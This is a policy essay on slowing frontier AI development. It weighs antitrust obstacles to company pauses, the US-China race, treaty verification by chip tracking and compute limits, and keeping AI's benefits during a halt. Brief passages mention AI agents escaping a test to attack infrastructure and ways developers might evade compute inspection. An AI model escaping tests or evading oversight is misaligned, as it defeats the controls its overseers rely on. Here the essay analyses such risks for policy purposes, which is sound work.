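
### Can companies agree to slow down together?

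A handful of companies could solve much of the problem by stopping together. In September, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He added that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle in the US to an agreement among companies to pause. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay new products are restricting what customers can buy. A court can fine a company up to $100 million and send an executive to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

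An agreement among AI companies to stop may violate US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, reasoning that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the antitrust statute.

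Each company can still pause on its own, and companies can usually develop technical safety standards together if those standards do not restrict competition more than necessary. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits. The cleanest solution is a law that imposes the limit on every company, so that they need no agreement. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, as long as the exemption did not cover prices, wages or customers.

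Legal suspicion of such agreements is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's plan, and asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A limit that froze every lab in its current position would benefit the leader most.

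The US government has so far left the responsibility for stopping to the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that they can "stop any time", according to KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). Each company can stop on its own, but if they agreed to stop together without the government's help, they might be breaking the law.

### The China argument

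Bessent's view of the race makes a national halt unlikely. In June he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). President Trump also rejects a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, expects neither major safety legislation nor global cooperation before a serious incident.

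The argument depends on how large the American lead is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the lead at around seven months. The true lead could be longer if American labs are withholding their best models, or shorter if someone steals one.

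Supporters of a slowdown reply that slower American labs would leave China less to copy. Chinese developers can learn from American research and products, and can train their own models on American models' answers, a method called distillation. If having nothing new to copy slowed Chinese labs to 60% of their usual speed, they would need almost 12 months to close a seven-month gap.

That reply is sensible, but the 60% is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. Chinese labs could keep copying American models already on the market. They also make their own discoveries, so with nothing to copy they would slow down but not stop. The reply therefore justifies a somewhat longer pause than the size of the lead would suggest, but not an indefinite one.

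It is also unclear what the US would lose by falling behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in AI models does not necessarily bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also questions whether the US would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

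A lead in AI is most valuable if the winner can control what it builds. If the winner probably can't, a country that comes second loses little, because a catastrophe would harm both. Officials who fear a Chinese victory and campaigners who fear losing control to AI therefore disagree about alignment at least as much as about China.

### What China says it wants

China officially supports both AI safety and countries' right to develop AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for keeping AI under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, a clear reference to American export controls on chips. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but neither this proposal nor the 2023 initiative includes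 a pause in development.

Xi raised the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he urged the US and China to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Trump said there that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The official Chinese account, by the news agency Xinhua, had a headline about the US-China relationship as a whole rather than AI (republished in Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

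Chinese academics have been cautiously positive. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the leaders' meeting in May made discussion of AI more pragmatic. But Fudan's researchers do not speak for the government, and China can make statements about human control without giving anything up. A better test would be whether China let foreigners inspect a data centre, but neither China nor the US has offered this.

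### What the two governments have agreed

At a White House summit in September, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

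If an attack like the one on Hugging Face hit a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an act of war. An American official could use the channel to explain that the agents had escaped from a test, and perhaps help stop them.

In Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. However, "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to approving it in a second.

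The G20, a group of large economies, is moving away from restraint. In September its members endorsed principles meant to speed up innovation and investment, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Before the September meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the US was also pressing members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

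None of these steps limits what anyone may train, but they give the two governments practice in talking about AI, and arms-control agreements have often started that way.

### How countries could verify a limit

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a full treaty. The US and China would lead it, and it would restrict new training runs according to the number of operations they use:

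| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | No restriction |

The prohibition would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4×10^24 operations to train. People could still use existing models.

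The treaty relies on AI chips because they are expensive and specialised, and because a frontier model needs thousands of them. Verification would work roughly as follows:

1. Each country finds its existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers.
2. Owners move the chips into monitored data centres. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, anywhere else.
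3. Inspectors follow new chips from the few factories that make them.
4. Inspectors with physical access to the data centres check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.
5. Governments ban research that would make general AI more capable or help developers evade inspection, and they interview researchers to check.

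The 16-chip limit makes sense alongside the thresholds. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24. Someone training in secret would need far more chips to reach 10^24 sooner, which would be harder to hide.

Finding the existing chips is probably the hardest step. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips first, and that armed forces may refuse to open secret data centres to a rival's inspectors. If countries didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let their rivals confirm it, but they would also lose the use of existing AI.

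Research is harder to inspect than chips, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, both of which make inspection easier. Scher and colleagues put the number of such people at thousands or tens of thousands. A government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Their small number would no longer help with detection if AI could do the research.

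If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could eventually act to disrupt its AI projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would end the US lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that a government could abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later.

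### Why limits on computing weaken

A compute limit works only if dangerous models need more computing power than it allows. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 operations today, that requirement would fall below 10^24 in a little over six years at the slowest of those rates and in about 20 months at the fastest.

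The range is so wide that nobody can say how long a limit would last. Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If people could eventually train a dangerous model on a home computer, Barnett thinks controlling AI by limiting computing power would probably become infeasible. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

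Distributed training might also let developers avoid the 16-chip limit by splitting the work on one large model across many small clusters connected by the internet, each under the limit. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or by looking for unusual data traffic, but a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

The most serious problem comes after someone has trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the trained model. Even if the developer deleted it, they could not prove to another country that no copies remained. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use even small clusters, which is far more intrusive than monitoring large training runs.

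Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a catastrophic one, even if it is harmless in itself. Some of the labs' internal models may already nearly fit that description, given how much they help with AI research. If so, the 2025 draft is partly out of date, because it does not restrict existing models. Barnett advises governments to protect their ability to restrict AI while that is still fairly easy, even if they don't want to impose restrictions yet.

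### How an agreement would end

Countries will be reluctant to join an agreement if they cannot see how it ends. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that defines the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and lapses. Most deal instead with a country that wants to leave early.

Finke imagines raising the compute limit in steps as the risk falls, and compares several ways of deciding when to raise it. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers might spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might dislike letting it decide. A country worried about unemployment could also read the same report differently from one worried about extinction.

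Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. A country could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly bought enough chips to catch up, the members would have time to respond before it finished building.

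Four months offers less protection against a member that leaves. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the US and China would keep their chips, so either could start a large training run as soon as its notice of withdrawal expired. They concede that destroying the chips would give everyone more warning, perhaps a decade, but they decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

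### Halt first, or slow down first?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want slower progress and talks with China, but they disagree about which should come first. In November, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. He therefore seems to object mainly to an American pause without China. He wants the US to seek cooperation while keeping its export controls on chips.

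Lifland proposes that the US halt AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead, while the US tried to slow China down.

The two sides differ mainly about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, no domestic policy can provide enough time. Amodei is more optimistic, but even the extra year or two he hopes for is longer than a lead of six or seven months. Unless export controls widen the gap considerably, Amodei's plan also needs China's cooperation, and Lifland is right that Amodei gives it little space in his November essay.

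Lifland's plan may also leave too little time for negotiation. New START, the nuclear treaty that the US and Russia signed in 2010, took about a year to negotiate, even though the two countries had decades of experience with arms control. A complete American halt could use up the whole US lead before negotiators agreed on how to count chips. The fallback also requires the US to know how far behind China is, but both countries keep their best models secret.

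Export controls make the choice harder. They extend how long the US can safely wait, but China objects to them more than to anything else, so keeping them may make an agreement less likely. The US could offer to relax them in return for inspections, although it would lose some of its lead if the deal collapsed.

A short halt with a published end date would be a reasonable compromise. Two months would use up about a third of the US lead, and China could respond with a visible step of its own, such as opening a data centre to inspectors. If China did nothing, the US would have lost two months but would know more about whether a longer halt was worth trying. Work on tracking chips could begin before the outcome is known, since both Amodei's plan and Lifland's depend on chip tracking.

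## Can a government restrain AGI development and still promote AI?

Countries will be more willing to join a halt if their hospitals, factories and schools can keep using AI during it. Continued use depends on what the halt restricts, because "AI development" covers several activities that need very different amounts of computing power.

### Four activities

A hospital can use an existing general model to draft letters, or adapt the model by training it further on the hospital's own letters or connecting it to patient records. A company can train a specialised system to find tumours in breast scans. None of this involves training general models more capable than any before them, which only the frontier labs and a few rivals do.

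The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues leaves training below 10^22 operations unrestricted, and some medical AI projects would need less than 1/200 of that. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text, so adapting a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of hospital letters would take about 4×10^19 operations. Training a model to read scans would take about 10^19 if it went through a million images 30 times, at 300 billion operations an image.

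Some specialised systems are much larger. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners published in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion letters of genetic code. By the same rule of thumb, training it took more than 2×10^24 operations, so the treaty would have prohibited it. Barnett would allow some training for narrow, safe purposes, but regulators would have to decide whether a biology model is safe. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data because they worried about misuse.

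| Restriction | Using existing models | Adapting them | Building specialised systems | Training more capable general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before a new model may help with frontier research | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Slower |
| Cap on a lab's research computing | More computing available | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected outside the lab | Much slower |
| Ban on training above a compute limit | Allowed | Allowed if only the added training counts | Allowed below the limit | Prohibited |
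| Hold on releasing new models | Existing models only | Existing models only | Unaffected | Continues inside the lab |
| Order to suspend a model | That model stops | That model stops | Unaffected | May continue |

Without the condition about added training, a law could count the lab's original 10^26 operations as well as the hospital's own, and the hospital could then break a training ban by making a small change to a model. The European Commission's guidance avoids this problem by normally treating someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

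### A health service under three restrictions

Suppose a health service has 20,000 doctors and nurses. A quarter of them use a general model for paperwork, which saves each half an hour a day, or 2,500 hours a day in total. Radiologists use a specialised system to check scans.

Under a 90-day waiting period, health service staff could use a new model as soon as it went on sale. For those 90 days, the lab could not use it to improve later models, so the health service might get the next model somewhat later. The waiting period would not affect the company that makes the scan reader unless that company was also a frontier lab.

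A cap on research computing might even improve the service at first. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of a lab's computing that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The health service might pay less or run the model on more documents, but it would wait longer for better models.

A training ban would leave both systems running. The scan company could retrain its system when hospitals bought new scanners, because that takes so little computing. The paperwork model would gradually become outdated, though staff could supply new drug guidelines as text with each request. After several years, the health service might be far behind where it could have been without the ban.

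A restriction that delays a stronger model sacrifices little if the model would bring only modest improvements, but much more if it could do work that existing models cannot. If it saved each user 36 minutes a day instead of 30, the 5,000 current users would gain 500 hours a day between them. Getting the other 15,000 staff to use the existing model would save 7,500 hours, 15 times as much. But if the stronger model could finish most of the paperwork by itself and save each user two hours a day, the current users alone would gain an extra 7,500 hours.

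### How much unused value is there?

Businesses could use AI much more than they do. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% do. If every industry reached that level, the number of businesses using AI would more than double without any new model. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), only 16% of US employees said they used AI daily.

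Profits show a similar gap. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before, even though models had improved a great deal. Better models alone do not seem to spread the benefits.

These figures do not show how much value is unused. A roofing company may have little for a chatbot to do, and a company that answers yes to McKinsey may have gained a lot or almost nothing. Some businesses may also be right to wait for better models because current ones make too many mistakes for their work.

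The Trump administration argued for wider AI adoption before most campaigners did. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) described limited and slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as a bigger obstacle to benefiting from AI than any shortage of models. It attributed this partly to distrust of the technology and complicated rules in sectors such as healthcare. Slowing frontier AI development would not solve these problems, but it would not make them worse.

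Restraining AGI development might even speed up the adoption of AI. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Venkatesh Rao, 2026) adapts a military saying in its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A hospital, for example, might take nine months to test and approve a new model. If the lab releases a model every four months, two newer ones will be out before staff can use the approved one, and managers may keep postponing the decision. If the lab released one a year, the approved model would still be the latest.

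Leicht compares pacing to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic, with developers adjusting their speed to what institutions can handle. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) thinks the labs may be sincere about pacing but would also benefit from time to work through the overhangs that rapid model improvement has caused. Labs that are still learning to sell their existing models would lose less from a slowdown than their warnings about competition suggest.

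Companies that help others adopt AI do not necessarily agree. In *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, Ravi Kumar (2026) opposes a slowdown, although his company, Cognizant, earns money by helping businesses use new technology.

### Powerful tools instead of AGI

Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a way to keep most of AI's benefits permanently, not just during a pause. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks systems are most dangerous when they are high in all three. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is highly capable but narrow and does not act on its own. A driverless car acts on its own but only drives. Aguirre would let companies build powerful tools like these but stop them from combining all three properties.

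He would enforce this partly through strict liability and partly by limiting computing to 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations a second for running it. Running a system at that limit would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the speed assumed earlier. The training limit would allow roughly today's largest training runs, based on what Sacks says leading models already use. Like other compute limits, this limit would have to fall as algorithms improved.

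Autonomy is harder to limit because developers can add it after training by giving a general model tools and running it repeatedly until it completes a task. A limit on training compute cannot prevent a customer from connecting an existing model to email, a bank account and a programming tool.

Customers also want autonomy. A system that drafts a doctor's referrals is more useful if it also books the appointment, chases the result and warns the doctor if it never arrives. Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that economic pressure would keep turning tools into agents because agents are more useful. To preserve Aguirre's distinction, a government would have to restrict how people use and adapt models, even though it wants to encourage both.

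A compromise is to require a person's approval for consequential actions. The referral system could collect results without approval but would need it to cancel an operation. This would keep much of the benefit in a hospital, where staff are already responsible for such decisions. It would lose more of the benefit in computer security, where a defender may have to respond within seconds. The requirement would not help if staff approved every request without reading it.

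### Use and research support each other

Frontier labs increasingly sell complete systems, not just models that other companies turn into products. Leicht points out in *Homeostatic AI progress* that this makes the labs' position easier to defend against competitors. A government that wants hospitals to use the best AI is therefore likely to end up promoting the companies it also wants to restrain.

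Customers can also help to improve later models. Larsen and Dean's proposed accounts include a separate entry for computing that serves customers but produces material the lab later uses in training. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a broader link, Narayanan and Kapoor's theory that AI progresses through feedback between research and real use. If they are right, promoting adoption also speeds up frontier development, though the effect may take years. If progress comes mainly from work inside the labs, adoption does less to advance capabilities and a research cap becomes more important.

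The most direct connection is money, because wider adoption helps pay for research. Achanta's *No Time For Pit Stops* reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $4 billion in the month of April 2026, compared with about $250 million a year when its finance chief joined two years earlier. At the rental price assumed earlier, that month's revenue would pay for about 28 training runs of 10^26 operations, although Anthropic has to spend much of it on serving customers.

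The need for money also makes it harder for a lab to stop. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post in favour of pacing, raises the concern that the two leading companies have to justify their valuations and pay off debts while competing with each other. A cap that let them earn more from existing models would ease that pressure. Investors may accept some restraint. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay in pretraining and the 14-day waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

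A government can let customers' payments fund research as long as higher sales do not automatically speed up that research. A fixed ceiling on research computing is better than a percentage cap at preventing such a speedup. The lab could spend its extra revenue on safety research, cheaper service or better products.

### Medicines

New medicines are the hardest benefit to give up, and Amodei argues for treating them differently from AI itself. In his June essay, he wanted strict testing of frontier models but worried that regulators would be too slow to approve products made with them. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, which could become backlogged if AI produced many more candidates.

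He suggests that regulators prepare now to accept AI predictions of toxicity, dose and other effects once those predictions are reliable. They could also accept synthetic control arms, which use existing data in place of some patients who would otherwise receive a standard treatment or placebo.

Suppose a more capable model could find a drug in one year, and approval takes seven and a half. Without a slowdown or reforms, patients would get the drug after eight and a half years. If a slowdown delayed the model by a year but reforms cut approval by two years, they would get it after seven and a half, so the reforms would more than make up for the slowdown. With the reforms and no slowdown, patients would get the drug even sooner, after six and a half years.

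A government should reform drug approval whether or not it slows AI, so the reform is not really a benefit of the slowdown. But the need for reform shows that the limits of the most advanced AI models are only one of several things holding up new treatments. For diseases that existing models and specialised systems can help to treat, a slowdown may do little harm. If a disease can't be treated without a much stronger general model, delaying that model by a year also delays treatment by a year.

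### Cyber defence

Stronger models help defenders as well as attackers. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that someone builds carelessly or uses maliciously. A waiting period would let defenders use the newest model straight away, as long as the law did not count their work as frontier research. A hold on release would keep the model from them unless the lab made an exception for trusted users.

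A halt at the frontier could both hurt and help defenders. If models that anyone can download are four months behind, defenders with access to the best models have about four months to find flaws before attackers have equally good tools. After a four-month halt, the downloadable models could catch up and that advantage would disappear. But attackers would also get no stronger tools from the frontier, so defenders would have a limited set of problems to fix instead of a growing one. The halt would help most if hospitals and software companies used the time to repair their systems.

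Existing models can also be dangerous, as Claude Mythos Preview showed, and a policy that restricts only new models would not address that danger. Anyone who thinks current models are too dangerous for general use has to support restricting their use as well as the training of new ones.

Barnett describes two ways to control a dangerous model after someone has trained it. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as weapons development or AI research, or they could check that chips run only approved models. Checking the model would be much less intrusive for a hospital, because inspectors would not need to see what staff asked it about patients. But this check would not stop someone from misusing an approved model.

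Running a model for longer can also make it more capable, since it has more time to reason, and restrictions on training would not prevent this. If a cap moved a lot of computing to customers, some of them could use it to get more dangerous results from an existing model or to do their own AI research. A law would need to cover large customers as well as the labs.

### Can a state restrain a company it depends on?

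If all 20,000 staff in the example used the paperwork model, the health service would lose 10,000 staff hours a day by suspending it. Managers might also have cut administrative jobs, leaving nobody to do the work by hand. A minister would be much more hesitant to suspend this model than a chatbot that few people used.

Barnett lists this dependence as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and he expects it to be hard to reverse. He also thinks dependence and AI companies' political influence make each other worse. If a company supplies the tax office, the army and most hospitals, officials have good reasons to listen to it and may have few people who can assess its claims independently.

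Restrictions on future models pose less of a problem because they would leave the health service's current model running. But a company could threaten to raise prices, move investment abroad or stop supporting older models if the government imposed a cap. Ministers might give in even if the threat was a bluff.

A government can reduce its dependence most cheaply at the start. It could require public services to be able to switch between at least two suppliers, keep copies of their own records and prompts, and practise working without AI for a day. Its contracts could require a lab to keep an older, approved model available for several years. These measures would add to the cost of AI in public services, and some managers would consider them wasteful until they needed them.

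### Britain promotes AI and tests it

Britain separates promoting AI from restraining AGI development more clearly than most countries. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, made 50 recommendations. They included at least a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, faster planning permission for data centres in special zones, and trials of AI in public services that the government would expand if they worked. Meanwhile, the AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies how to keep them safe.

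Ritchie and colleagues quote Peter Kyle, then technology minister, who said Britain should lead in "seizing the opportunities of AI, as we have done on AI safety". But they say that growth and better public services compete with the aim of reducing risk. They propose a flexible regulator that would oversee only the most advanced AI development, alongside work to remove barriers to AI adoption.

The conflict is clearest in Britain's handling of its promised law on the most powerful models. By mid-2025, the plan to promote AI was well under way, but the law had still not passed. The institute therefore needed companies' cooperation to examine unreleased models and could not order a lab to stop.

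In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. The institute also tests Anthropic's models, so the state became a possible customer of a company whose products it tests. That does not mean the institute treated Anthropic leniently, and it has since published worrying findings about frontier models in general. But a regulator with the power to block a model should not report to the minister responsible for buying it.

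### China's "AI Plus"

China's cabinet, the State Council, published guidelines for the "AI Plus" programme in August 2025. They cover science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. New kinds of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are supposed to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guidelines contain no method for measuring these shares, so local governments may find it easy to report success.

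In a speech published as *卢周来：技术加速主义不是资本主义未来的答案，而是问题本身* (2026), the Chinese professor Lu Zhoulai contrasts this approach with America's. Lu says America has about 70% of the world's AI computing and China about 25%, but that by February 2026 people were using Chinese models more than any others. In his view, America develops AI to increase financial returns, whereas China fits it into plans for industry, security and social stability, and has more ways outside the market to manage the risks. He isn't neutral, since he argues that AI could bring down capitalism. But if his figures are roughly right, a country can use AI very widely with much less computing than the leader.

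China promotes frontier research as well as adoption. Its AI Plus guidelines also call for more capable foundation models, the general models on which companies build other products. The government promotes all four activities and restrains mainly what companies offer to the public.

China's aims of controlling and promoting AI conflicted when it wrote its rules on generative AI. The draft of April 2023 would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no developer could guarantee for so much text. The final version, published in July, asked them to take effective measures to improve the data and exempted research on systems they did not offer to the public. These changes made it much easier to develop AI in China, but the exemption also covered internal research, where many of the risks from AGI would arise.

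### America promotes both sides of the table

American policy documents usually promise both innovation and security. The 2025 plan, "Winning the Race", called for faster AI adoption and more data centres, but also for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. The June 2026 executive order in the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* provides for classified tests of AI models and wider use of AI to protect computers from intruders.

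When Trump announced the voluntary accord with six companies in September, he also backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A data centre can run existing models for hospitals or train a more powerful one. By supporting construction without limiting research computing, the administration promotes both uses and lets the companies decide how to divide the chips between them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which would require a company to move chips from research to serving customers.

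In the United States, promoting AI and restraining it conflicted most clearly over exports. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to help American companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. Less than a year later, a government export-control order made Anthropic suspend two of its best models. The order stopped customers from using those models but did not necessarily stop Anthropic from training the next ones. Someone who worried about AGI but favored wider use of AI would want almost the reverse.

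If officials feared that customers would misuse the models, limiting research would not have solved the problem. Testing the models against a published standard before release would have worked better than a sudden order afterwards. A hospital that had built its paperwork around one of those models could then have relied on it with more confidence, or known in advance to choose another.
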